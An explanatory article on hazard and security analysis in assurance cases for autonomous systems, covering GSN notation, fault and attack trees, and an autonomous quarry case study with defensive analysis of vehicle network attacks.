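# Hazard and vulnerability analysis in the design of autonomous systems, and its place in assurance cases

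## Assurance cases, hazards and vulnerabilities

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety and a security case when the property is the ability to withstand attack. The builders of a railway signalling system or a driverless truck write one to persuade somebody else, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, that the system is fit to operate. The reader's job is to look for flaws in the argument or evidence.

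A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the train cannot leave with a door open". Evidence is the test results, analyses and records that bear on the claim, and the argument is the explanation of why this evidence is enough. A large assurance case breaks the main claim into smaller and smaller claims until a test report or a calculation can settle each one.

Much of what an assurance case has to address comes from hazard analysis, in which engineers search a design, ideally before anyone builds it, for ways it could hurt people. Security engineers also search for flaws that an attacker could use. If both searches miss a danger, the case will contain no claim about it, and probably nobody will have tested for it.

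### From Piper Alpha to the structured argument

Until the 1970s, British safety law was a mass of detailed rules, many written in response to accidents. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the move away from such rules to a committee under Lord Robens, which recommended in 1972 that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that the law should set goals and leave the methods open. Two years later, an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. Another accident, at Seveso in Italy, released a large quantity of dioxin, and European law then began to require written safety reports from hazardous plants. The British nuclear industry had already begun writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957.

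Most people associate safety cases with the destruction of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people. According to a speaker's summary in Hansard (1990), Lord Cullen's public inquiry believed that gas leaked after night staff tried to restart a pump, unaware that its safety valve was missing. Cullen made 106 recommendations and the government accepted them all, according to *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations*. Regulations made in 1992 required the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case showing that it had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. From the end of November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted case.

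The regime seems to have helped, but it is hard to say how much, because the disaster itself had also frightened companies into action. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found evidence of a substantial fall in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. Researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and ten of the other twelve gave the main credit to Cullen's report. There were also complaints about paperwork, which have continued ever since.

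The explicit argument has a separate origin, in computing. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers preparing the safety case had no good way to fit computers into it. According to Rushby, they responded by requiring an argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. For years afterwards authors wrote these arguments as continuous prose, which reviewers had to annotate and cross-reference to find the reasoning. Authors then turned to diagrams to make the reasoning easier to find.

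The practice has since spread widely. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, list military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that require explicit safety cases. American regulators ask for one with each new infusion pump. In Britain, higher-risk residential buildings have needed what amounts to a safety case since the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017 (Stroud, *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future*, 2026).

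### Two notations

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six elements.

| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | System X can tolerate single component failures |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning from smaller goals to a larger one | Argue by eliminating all hazards |
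| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Fault tree for hazard H1 |
| Context | Rounded box | Definitions and scope | The list of identified hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement deliberately left without support | All credible hazards have been identified |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a choice | An industry standard permits this approach |

Two kinds of arrow join them. An arrow with a solid head runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and one with a hollow head runs from the goal to its context, assumptions and justifications. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. An assumption or context also applies to everything below the point where it is attached, so a doubtful assumption near the top puts the whole case in doubt.

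Adelard, a London consultancy, developed the other common notation, claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), which has only those three elements. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives the sample claim that "all identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log", and lets authors omit the argument where the step is obvious. Rushby finds the two notations similar, except that CAE puts more weight on justifying each step, while a GSN diagram conveys the overall structure. A step can be unsound in either notation. In Rushby's example, showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe, because safety depends on how the parts act together. A common way to avoid this problem is to divide the claim by hazard instead of by component.

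The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish its truth. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering. Systems and software assurance. Assurance case*, specifies what a case must contain and how its parts fit together, but sets no requirement on the quality of the contents. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies still typically write assurance cases as free text rather than diagrams, and mentions a preliminary safety case for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces that already ran to 200 pages.

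### The vocabulary, on a pavement

Safety engineers and security engineers developed separate vocabularies, and analysing an autonomous system requires both. An invented example shows how their terms relate. A small wheeled robot carries groceries from a shop to nearby homes. It leaves the shop's yard through a gate and crosses a pavement where people walk. The robot uses a camera and trained image-recognition software to look for pedestrians, and an operator in an office can send it commands over the mobile phone network.

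Harm is injury or damage, such as a pedestrian's broken hip. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to harm if the surroundings are bad enough. For example, it is a hazard if the robot is crossing the pavement too fast to stop for a person ahead, although no one is harmed if the pavement is empty. A cause is whatever brings the hazard about, such as a worn brake, low sun in the camera or a mistaken command from the office. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of the harm.

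Security engineers begin with assets, which are anything of value that someone might damage or steal. Here they include the pedestrian's safety, the groceries, the camera footage and control of the robot. A threat is a way someone could damage or steal an asset, such as a stranger taking over the controls. A vulnerability is a flaw that makes the threat possible, such as the robot obeying any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it. An attack is the actual use of that flaw, such as someone sending "proceed" while a pedestrian is walking past the gate.

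That attack is another cause, like a worn brake or low sun, of the hazard the safety engineers had already listed. This is the main reason to analyse safety and security together. The two overlap only partly, since stealing camera footage causes no physical harm and brakes can wear out without an attacker.

A countermeasure is a step taken against a hazard or a vulnerability. It may be a requirement, a design change, or a task such as an inspection. For example, making a robot reject any command without a valid digital signature would close a vulnerability to forged commands, but it would not address the hazard of a worn brake.

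### One hazard from discovery to claim

Suppose the design team finds the pavement hazard in a workshop and enters it in its hazard log as H1. The team then rates H1 high, because a collision could seriously injure a frail person and the robot passes the gate forty times a day beside a busy street. The rating determines how much effort the team must put into controlling the hazard.

The team then turns H1 into a requirement that somebody can test. The gatepost hides people until they are one metre in front of the robot, which gives the wording: "When leaving the yard, the robot shall stop short of any person who comes into its path one metre or more ahead." Whether a design can meet this is a matter of simple mechanics. A robot travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* between the person's appearance and the start of braking, and a deceleration *a*, stops in a distance

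*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*.

The robot normally travels at 1.5 metres per second. With a delay of 0.4 seconds and wet leaves limiting its deceleration to 0.75 metres per second squared, it needs 2.1 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian. At 0.8 metres per second, it needs about 0.75 metres and meets the requirement with 25 centimetres to spare.

The team can get that lower speed in several ways, and machinery engineers prefer some to others. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) sets out the order given in the machinery standard EN ISO 12100. Designers should remove or limit the hazard in the design itself if they can, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to users. A motor that cannot exceed 0.8 metres per second is the preferred kind of measure, but it makes every delivery slow. The team instead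 chooses a separate speed limiter that acts near gates. This keeps the robot useful but adds a new way to fail, because the limiter depends on information about where the gates are.

The team then gathers evidence by running braking trials on wet leaves, measuring the delay from camera to brake, checking that the limiter engages at every gate on the route, and testing the detector on people of different heights and in different clothing. Each result supports a small claim, such as "the robot decelerates at 0.75 metres per second squared or better on the worst expected surface", and together the small claims support the larger claim that the design adequately controls H1. In GSN, the larger claim is a goal, the stopping-distance reasoning is a strategy beneath it, the trial reports are solutions at the bottom, and the description of the gate and the street is context.

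A reader can challenge an argument in this form piece by piece. If the image-recognition software sometimes needs a second attempt, doubling the delay to 0.8 seconds, the stopping distance grows to about 1.07 metres and the claim fails, even though every braking trial was sound. The vulnerability belongs under the same goal, because trials with the limiter on prove very little if a stranger can switch it off by radio. The argument therefore also needs a claim that the robot rejects forged commands, supported by a security test.

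### The two claims every such argument needs

Controlling H1 alone does not make the robot safe, because the robot may also tip over on a kerb, catch fire while charging or block a wheelchair user's way. An argument from hazards therefore has to establish that the team's list includes every hazard the system really has, and that the design adequately controls each hazard on the list.

Rushby illustrates this with an example from the GSN standard, a small control system with three hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design, shows that H1 cannot occur. Fault trees put the likelihood of H2 below one in a million per year and that of H3 below one in a thousand. The conclusion is that the system is acceptably safe, assuming there are no other hazards. In the standard, "all credible hazards have been identified" is an assumption, which in GSN is by definition a statement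 the author has chosen not to support. Rushby supports it with a description of the hazard analysis and a reason for believing that the method used would find every hazard. He also points out a flaw that a reviewer ought to catch, which is that the argument covers each hazard separately and ignores combinations of them.

Completeness is much harder to support. No trial can show that the analysis has overlooked nothing, whereas a brake trial can show that a robot stops in 0.75 metres. An author can offer only indirect evidence, such as who took part in the analysis, which methods they used, whether a different method found anything new, and whether accidents to similar machines match entries on the list. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* proposes keeping this evidence in a separate confidence argument, so that the safety argument deals only with how the design manages each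 risk. Reviewers can then see more easily where the support is weak.

Assurance cases are also prone to confirmation bias, because someone whose task is to show that a system is safe tends to notice the evidence that it is. Hawkins, in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists this bias among the weaknesses of current practice, along with safety cases written after the design is finished and safety cases produced only as paperwork. A hazard analyst looks for ways the system could be unsafe, which is a good reason to do the hazard analysis early and base the argument on it.

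### What each technique looks for

Six techniques recur in the cases that follow. Each gets a short introduction here, and later sections go through the procedures.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "late" to what the designer intended for each part of a design. Applying "late" to the robot's stop command, for example, leads the team to consider camera delay. The technique is good at finding departures from normal operation that no single specialist would have thought of.

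Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts. For each way the camera, brake or battery can fail, the analyst traces the effect on the whole robot, and often ranks the results by a risk priority number, the product of scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. FMEA covers single failures thoroughly but is weaker on combinations of failures.

A fault tree works down from one unwanted event to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Suppose a robot fails to stop if its brake fails, or if its camera and bumper sensor both fail. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000 for the brake and 1 in 1,000 each for the camera and bumper sensor, and the failures are independent, the chance that the robot fails to stop is about 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the brake. An attack tree has the same structure but shows an attacker's steps instead of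 failures.

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst first diagrams who or what commands each part of the system. The analyst then identifies when it would be unsafe for each command to be missing, wrongly given, mistimed or of the wrong duration, and looks for reasons why that might happen. These reasons need not involve a component failure. For example, the operator in the office may tell the robot to proceed when it is unsafe because the video picture is two seconds old.

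Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a term used mainly in the car industry, covers listing hazards and rating them in particular driving situations. The ratings determine how strictly engineers must control each hazard.

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the security counterpart of hazard analysis. The team lists assets, threats and the paths an attacker could take, then rates each attack by how much damage it would do and how easy it would be to carry out.

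### Joining three techniques in one argument

A company that uses several of these techniques ends up with several thick reports, and may be tempted to cite each one whole, as a single circle at the bottom of the assurance case diagram. A reader then learns that a fault tree exists but very little about how it relates to safety. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) presents a reusable argument pattern, made up of three modules, that brings the details of fault trees, FMEA and STPA into one case.

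The top module, M, divides the claim of safety by kind of hazard. Failures of single parts go to FMEA, and dangerous events at the level of the whole system go to fault trees and STPA. Below it, module CR (for "causal reasoning") follows the logic of whichever technique is in use:

- A fault tree supplies minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the event. The argument is that a design change has eliminated each of the likelier ones, or made it acceptably rare.
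- FMEA supplies failure modes with high risk priority numbers. The argument is that the analysts identified each one correctly and that a change to the design mitigates it.
- STPA supplies accidents, the hazards behind them and the unsafe control actions behind those. The argument is that constraints on the system's behaviour, built into the design, prevent all of the unsafe actions.

The third module, HC, covers the countermeasures. For each one, the case must include a requirement, a design change that implements it, and a check that the change works. The treatment of H1 above followed the same steps.

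Gleirscher and Carlan try the pattern on a simplified controller for train doors. One system-level event is that the train departs with open doors. The fault tree yields a likely combination of faults, a broken optical encoder (which measures the door's position) together with faulty infrared sensors, and the designers respond with more robust sensors. FMEA works bottom-up from the failure mode "door controller calculates wrong door position". Better sensors help here too, but the analysis also adds a wiring check during assembly and a new requirement that the controller detect inconsistent data. The two techniques partly confirm and partly add to each other, which is the best argument for using both. The example leaves out STPA, and the STPA part of the pattern remains a template.

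The evidence that the pattern is useful is slight. Eighteen master's students, in six groups of three, analysed three systems and then wrote safety arguments. Four of the groups could apply an early version of the pattern directly, which suggests that trained people can follow it. But no group worked without the pattern, so we cannot tell whether it improved their arguments.

The pattern works well for showing that the listed hazards are controlled, down to the individual failure. It is much less help in showing that the list is complete, which is the hardest part to support. Gleirscher and Carlan leave for future work the argument that a given analysis was trustworthy. They also set aside common-cause failures, in which one event such as a flood disables several parts at once, and the pattern does not cover attackers.

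### Why autonomy makes the work harder

Driverless machines are not new. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) cites London's Docklands Light Railway, which has a good safety record. But its trains run on tracks the public cannot easily reach, and a signalling system controls all the traffic. The delivery robot has neither advantage, and it differs from older machines in four ways that matter to the analyst.

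In a conventional car, many faults never become accidents because the driver notices something odd and slows down. Designers have relied on this, often without writing it down. When there is no driver, somebody has to identify each way a driver would have prevented an accident, and either replace it or show that the system can do without it. Handing control back to a human is often impracticable, so McDermid and colleagues make behaviour outside the intended operating conditions a separate phase of their safety process.

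The surroundings are also open-ended. A pavement may hold a child on a scooter, a dog on a long lead or someone in a carnival costume, and no list of such things is ever complete. Goals are vague as well. A person asked to drive from York to London fills in thousands of unstated details, but for a machine the designers must settle them in advance or leave them to training. McDermid and colleagues conclude that for many autonomous systems it is only realistic to identify hazards scenario by scenario. Claiming that the hazard analysis is complete then means claiming that it covers enough scenarios, which is itself a concern. Even simple hardware involves hidden assumptions. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat, and so depends on what the workers are wearing.

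Evidence is also limited to the conditions in which it was gathered. Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation*, tested the parts of a small self-driving model car and found that its laser scanner, with a range of 12 metres, worked reliably in smaller indoor rooms. That is good evidence for a claim about small rooms, but it would support almost no claim about driving on a street.

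Learned behaviour is a deeper problem for these methods. Traditional standards assign a safety function an integrity level according to the risk, and each level comes with a table of development measures for the software. These measures are designed for software that a programmer wrote line by line. The required failure rates are also a problem. Adler and Klaes note that a function at the strictest level may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands, whereas in 2022 trained models for common classification tasks typically misclassified between one in ten and one in a thousand cases. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a robot takes many pictures of the same pedestrian and can safely miss her in one. If the errors were independent, a model that misses one picture in a hundred would miss all three in a sequence of three once in a million sequences. But a dark coat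 that causes a miss in one frame will probably cause one in the next, so the errors are not independent.

Adler and Klaes conclude that developers should argue individually, in an assurance case, that the measures they chose are sufficient. A checklist standard also rests on an argument, but an implicit one that can stop being valid without anyone noticing, for example when safety functions are no longer simple. The proposal is persuasive, but it shifts a heavy burden onto whoever reads the case. There are also few examples to learn from because, as Sivakumar and colleagues complain, researchers who propose safety cases for learned components often do not publish a complete one.

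The last difference is that the robot depends on a network for maps, software updates and commands from the office, and an attacker could get in through any of those connections. Engineers can measure how often worn brakes fail, and two independent safeguards rarely fail at the same time. But an attacker chooses when to attack, and can defeat both safeguards together if one flaw gives access to both. The fault tree made the pair of sensors look very reliable by multiplying their failure probabilities, which isn't valid when one attack can disable both. A single software flaw may also be present in every robot in the fleet.

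## An autonomous quarry: adding attackers to a hazard argument

For ten weeks in late 2018, eight driverless HX2 load carriers moved broken rock around Skanska's Vikan Kross quarry, near Gothenburg in Sweden. The carriers were battery-powered research prototypes from Volvo Construction Equipment and were not on sale. According to MEED's *Electrified equipment cuts carbon emissions*, a 70-tonne electric excavator fed a mobile crusher, and a hybrid wheel loader organised the material on the site. The carriers took the rock from the mobile crusher up to a fixed one. Trellis' *Can Volvo and Skanska create world's first ultra low emission quarry* reports that they followed a pre-programmed GPS loop, recharged once per circuit, roughly every ten minutes, and had a vision system for detecting people and obstacles. Volvo CE's *Carbon emissions reduced by 98% at Volvo Construction Equipment* also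 reports a 40% cut in operator costs.

Nobody rides in the carriers. A fleet control system manages traffic and assigns each carrier its missions, while an operator watches from a control room. A worker with a handheld unit can also steer one carrier at a time, for example to take it away for repair. Every carrier therefore depends heavily on the wireless network and on receiving correct commands, according to the University of York's *Controlling interactions with other systems*. A network fault could send a carrier the wrong way, and so could an attacker who got onto the network and sent a command.

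### The attack-modelling loop

Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden and the firm Knightec used an autonomous quarry of this kind to show how a safety team can take such a person into account. Šurković, Hanić and colleagues, in *Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process*, began with a description of the quarry's architecture and a list of hazards based on ISO 17757, the international standard for the safety of autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. They wanted to know which of those hazards an attacker could bring about. Their method adds a loop to the ordinary safety process, which the team enters once it has identified hazards and set safety goals:

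1. Choose an asset that somebody might want to attack.
2. Find the vulnerabilities that expose it.
3. Estimate what an attacker would gain by breaking it, as a form of risk assessment.
4. Work out how an attacker could exploit each vulnerability.
5. Turn the countermeasures into safety requirements, then repeat the loop for the next asset.

The team can run the loop again whenever the system changes. It needs the safety engineers' documents as well as the system description, because a safety mechanism can itself add vulnerabilities. *Towards Attack Models in Autonomous Systems of Systems*, a shorter paper by the same group (Šurković, Hanić and colleagues), makes this point with the example of a monitor that has the power to stop a carrier. An attacker who can deceive the monitor can stop the carrier too.

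For the quarry, the asset is each carrier's controller area network (CAN), the shared wiring over which a vehicle's computers, sensors and brakes exchange messages. The researchers took three weaknesses of such networks from an existing description of attacks on road vehicles: poor control over who may connect, no encryption, and no check on who sent a message. An attacker could use these weaknesses in four ways. A forgery attack sends the brakes a command that seems to come from a legitimate device. A denial-of-service attack floods the network with irrelevant data so real messages cannot get through. A replay attack repeatedly transmits data to disturb the brakes, and an eavesdropping attack steals data.

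The published example skips the third step of the loop. It doesn't estimate what anyone would gain by attacking a quarry vehicle, although this would affect the priorities. An extortionist who wants to halt production would probably choose flooding, whereas a competitor might only eavesdrop, which injures nobody.

### The published argument

The result is an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that the quarry is acceptably safe to operate, and a context box defines "acceptably safe" by reference to ISO 17757. A strategy divides this goal by hazard. The diagram follows one hazard, that a carrier loses its way or collides with something, and its goal is that the design mitigates this hazard. A second strategy divides that goal into six, numbered G3 to G8, by the failures that could lead to the hazard. Šurković and colleagues explain how flooding the CAN could cause each failure.

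| Goal | Failure to prevent or mitigate | How flooding could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| G3 | The carrier lacks information about its situation | Sensor readings do not arrive in real time |
| G4 | Nobody can stop the carrier remotely or in an emergency | The emergency stop does not get through |
| G5 | The carrier does not detect an object in time | Its modules cannot exchange messages, so it does not avoid the obstacle |
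| G6 | Other computing work slows down object detection | The extra load delays the processor |
| G7 | Commands arrive late or not at all | Irrelevant packets block the channel |
| G8 | A software update is incomplete or faulty | The flood interrupts the update |

All six goals rest on a single lower goal, G9, which is that the design mitigates a denial-of-service attack on the CAN. Four solutions support G9: hardware isolation, authentication of data frames (the units that carry messages on a CAN), filtering of unauthenticated information, and blocking of large numbers of packets.

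The diagram shows that the emergency stop, the obstacle detector and the remote command all depend on the same wiring. One attack could therefore disable all three, though a safety engineer might have counted them as separate protections against a collision. This is why a packet filter belongs in the safety case, even though it looks like a matter for the IT department.

### Testing the argument

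Šurković and colleagues name eleven causes of the hazard, but only six of them become failure goals in the diagram. The five without a goal are material on a sensor that the software mistakes for an object, a detected object placed in the wrong position, inaccurate terrain data, an inaccurate position after the loss of satellite corrections, and inaccurate planning information. The diagram is only part of a larger argument, so the researchers may have dealt with these causes elsewhere. But its strategy is to argue over the identified failures, so a reviewer who compared it with the list would ask why five are missing.

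A more serious problem is that the six failure goals have nothing beneath them except G9. Even if G9 is true and no flood can ever succeed, a carrier may detect a person too late because there is dust on the lens, and a stop command may get lost in a radio dead spot. G5 and G7 can therefore be false even when everything that supports them is true. Some of the missing material appears in the diagram, but only as context, which nobody has to support with evidence. For example, one context box mentions measures for detecting objects in bad conditions, and another mentions the management of processor resources. The argument would be better with two goals under each failure, one for accidental causes and one for attacks. Under G5, trials in dust, rain and low sun would support the first, and G9 would support the second.

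The text also names forgery as a possible cause of the hazard, but the argument in the diagram covers only flooding. A flood can be detected by its volume, while a forged brake command may be a single message of ordinary length, which a limit on the number of packets would let through. Authentication would stop it unless the attacker has stolen a key, so some of the existing measures could also support a goal about forgery. However, a replayed recording of a genuine message will pass an authentication check unless the message also carries a counter or a time stamp.

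Even against flooding, the four measures are not equally useful. The devices on a CAN share one line, and when two start transmitting at once, the message with the higher priority goes first. A device that keeps sending high-priority junk can crowd out an emergency-stop message even if every receiver recognises the junk and ignores it, so authentication by the receivers does little against a flood. Isolation, filtering and blocking work only where they keep the junk off the line.

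Answering these questions requires testing, but the diagram contains no tests. Its four solutions are design measures, not evidence. "Hardware isolation", for example, describes what the designers intend to build but doesn't show that it works. Gleirscher and Carlan's argument pattern requires a check on every countermeasure. Here, engineers could flood the CAN through each external connection at the highest rate the hardware allows and measure how long an emergency stop command takes to reach the brakes. They should do this with authentication switched on, because checking each message takes time and G6 and G7 both concern delay.

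Šurković and colleagues caution that attackers adapt unpredictably, so an assumption in the case may stop being true without warning, and a countermeasure that was once strong enough may no longer be. They conclude that a team has to revisit a case covering security more often than one covering only safety, and may also have to argue that it installs patches promptly. With a static diagram like theirs, they say, any update to a running system would mean rebuilding the case from scratch. They would like cases that adapt while the system runs, but leave that to future work. They also acknowledge that they brought in security after much of the safety work was complete, whereas a joint case would need it throughout development.

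### Hazards between machines

The argument about the CAN concerns what happens inside one vehicle, but much of the danger in a quarry comes from the way separate machines affect each other. A carrier with no faults can still hit the wheel loader if it receives the loader's position too late. Engineers call a group of separately designed machines that work together a "system of systems", and behaviour that arises only from their interaction "emergent". In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, also at Mälardalen, combined a hazard and operability study with fault trees to look for hazards of this sort in an electric quarry.

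HAZOP began in the chemical industry, where a team would apply guide words to parameters such as pressure and temperature. The team first writes a full description of the system and breaks it into parts, each with its own parameters. It then applies every guide word to every parameter and discards the combinations that make no sense. For each remaining deviation, the team records the possible causes and consequences. If the consequences matter, the team recommends a remedy before moving on to the next deviation.

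Ul Muram and colleagues examined eight systems in the quarry, and adapted the guide words to messages. "Late" means that a message arrives too late to be of use, "more" that it goes to too many receivers or repeats itself, and "reverse" that its source and destination have changed places. (SHARD, a relative of HAZOP, treats the flow of data in software in a similar way, and car engineers have devised guide words for deliberate attacks.) These are four of the published rows, slightly shortened:

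| Guide word | Deviation | Possible causes | Possible consequences | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The position of the wheel loader or crusher arrives late | Link manipulated or down; loss of GPS signal | Carrier too close to other machines | Roadside short-range radio |
| More | The site management system receives a message twice | Carrier keeps resending it | Carrier too close to machines or people | Priorities for communication |
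| Incorrect | A carrier receives the wrong mission or path | Wrong command; system fails to detect a human command | Injury; carrier enters an area where people work | Efficient networking protocol |
| No | The camera does not detect an obstacle | Poor lighting; blind spot; object too far away | Injury; environmental damage; carrier too close to other machines | More sensors; site manager takes control |

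The deviations are more convincing than the remedies. An efficient networking protocol does nothing to stop a wrong mission from being delivered. It would be better for the carrier to reject any route through an area where people are working. In these rows, only the word "manipulated" suggests an attacker, and the remedy beside it is more radio equipment, which would give that attacker another point of attack. Running the results through the attack-modelling loop would probably have revealed this problem.

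The analysts then built fault trees for three outcomes: human injury, machine damage and mission failure. In the tree for human injury, a carrier enters a restricted area or a person walks into a loading area, and the carrier then fails to keep its distance. The branches below cover failures of communication, obstacle detection, software, batteries and mechanical parts. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may fail because of a fault in its mirror motor, position encoder, light emitter or light receiver. Communication may fail because the network connection is lost or a person gives the wrong command.

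The fault tree shows which deviations contribute to the same accident, which is hard to see in a HAZOP worksheet because each deviation has its own row. Ul Muram and colleagues conclude that communication failure is the most vulnerable point, and they cite other research that ranks sensor failure second among the problems of autonomous vehicles. But they assigned no probabilities to the events in their trees, so their conclusion is a judgement. They also did not write an assurance case. According to the *SUCCESS Final Technical Report*, the wider project later developed a framework for assuring such combined systems and tried it on a range of quarry operations.

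### Failures and attacks in one tree

The fault tree includes the event "Carrier receives the wrong mission", which an attacker can also cause by forging a command. The natural next step is to join the fault analysis with an analysis of attacks. Fault trees came out of Bell Labs in the 1960s, according to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023), and security researchers proposed attack trees as their counterpart in the 1990s. Both use the same basic gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, and the event above an OR gate happens if at least one does.

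Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) compared fourteen methods for analysing safety and security together in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, and found that half of them combine fault trees with attack trees. The simplest method treats an event at the bottom of a fault tree as an attacker's goal and attaches an attack tree beneath it. This method can represent an attack that causes a failure, but not a failure that creates an opening for an attack. Other methods let failures and attacks mix at any level.

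A small example shows the arithmetic. All the probabilities in it are invented, and they cover one year at a quarry:

- The site manager mistakenly sends a carrier into an area where people are working: 0.02.
- An attacker gets onto the wireless network: 0.1.
- Once there, the attacker gets a carrier to accept a forged mission into that area: 0.5.
- A carrier in that area fails to detect a person in its path: 0.01.

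An AND gate multiplies probabilities, so the chance of a forged mission is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. An OR gate joins the forged mission to the mistaken one. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.069.

A collision also requires the detector to fail, so a final AND gate gives 0.069 × 0.01 = 0.00069, or about 7 in 10,000.

This calculation treats the events as independent. Now suppose that the attacker also floods the CAN, as in the argument about the carriers, and so disables the detector. Every forged mission then ends in a collision, and the total becomes

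0.05 + (0.95 × 0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0502,

or about 5 in 100. The risk is more than 70 times higher because one person can now cause both failures. Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, replace the assumption of independence with a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions and allows for a chosen degree of dependence between them. They tested the method in simulations of connected vehicles. A quarry operator who wanted to use it would still have to find out how strong the dependence is.

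Fault trees and attack trees also treat OR gates differently. As Kolb and colleagues explain, a fault tree adds the probabilities and subtracts the overlap, as above, while an attack tree takes the largest value because it assumes the attacker follows the most promising route. Applied to the two ways of misdirecting a carrier, the attack-tree rule gives 0.05 and leaves out the site manager's mistakes. An analyst who merges the trees has to keep both rules, and use the attack-tree rule only where an attacker is choosing between routes.

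An attacker can also choose when to act. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives an example of a system with two components, which fails if either is disabled. An attack costs 10 units and disables a component only if it has a fault, which has a probability of 0.5. An attacker who must act before knowing about any faults can attack one component, with a 0.5 chance of success, or spend 20 on attacking both and raise the chance to 0.75. An attacker who can see the faults first attacks only a component that already has one. This also succeeds with a probability of 0.75, but costs at most 10, and 7.5 on average. At the quarry, the equivalent would be someone who waits for fog to blind the cameras before sending a forged mission.

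Safety and security can also conflict. The standard example is a locked door, which keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire. An emergency stop that anyone can trigger protects workers but lets a stranger halt production. Kolb and colleagues found that none of the fourteen methods had introduced new constructs for such interactions, and that nobody had tried them on a large case.

### Why attack probabilities are weaker

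Engineers can count brake failures, but they have no comparable record of attacks on quarry vehicles. Victims may not report an attack, or may never notice it. A published exploit may make a very unlikely attack easy within days, and a patch may make it unlikely again. Defences also change how likely attacks are, because attackers respond to them.

Researchers have long doubted these numbers. Brooke and Paige adapted fault trees to security in 2003, and *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) reports that they preferred to use the trees to find out how a system fails, because calculating probabilities was debatable. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg avoids part of the problem by assigning probabilities to failures and costs to attacks.

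A tree is useful without any numbers. In the quarry example, the smallest combination that leads from an attack to a collision at first has three parts: access to the network, a carrier that accepts the forged mission, and a failed detector. If the attacker can use the same access to disable the detector, the detector no longer offers independent protection. An assurance case can use that finding by requiring that nobody who gets onto the wireless network can reach the detector's wiring. The requirement makes sense whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

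### SAFT-GT: rebuilding the trees automatically

Šurković and colleagues worried that a static case would go out of date as attackers adapted. One response is to have software rebuild the analysis whenever the system or the known threats change. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* with a set of programs called SAFT-GT. Their test system is a drone that a computer steers over Wi-Fi, and one hazard is that it flies into a person.

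A safety expert first writes a fault tree by hand and marks the events that an attacker could also cause, such as the loss of control messages. SAFT-GT then inspects the running system to find which software components exchange data and which library versions they use. It looks up those versions in public databases of known vulnerabilities and generates an attack tree for each vulnerable component. One entry for the drone is a real flaw in a messaging library that lets an attacker flood a target with unwanted traffic.

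"Messages get lost" in the fault tree is a much more general event than a flaw in version 2.1.1 of a library, so the researchers wrote reusable fragments that supply the steps between the fault tree and these attack trees. An attack tree is attached only if the flaw affects the right component and does the right sort of damage, which in this case means seriously affecting the system's availability. A program called a model checker then calculates the mean time to failure, the average time before the hazard occurs. The drone's control software can use the result when it decides whether to change its configuration.

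A simplified tree in the paper shows how the parts combine, using illustrative probabilities. The drone hits a person if a rotor is damaged (0.7), if the software miscalculates (0.2) or if a flooding attack succeeds. The attack requires somebody to identify the receiving components (0.1) and generate the traffic (0.8), so its probability is 0.08. Combining the three causes with an OR gate gives a probability of about 0.78 that the drone hits a person, compared with 0.76 without the attacker.

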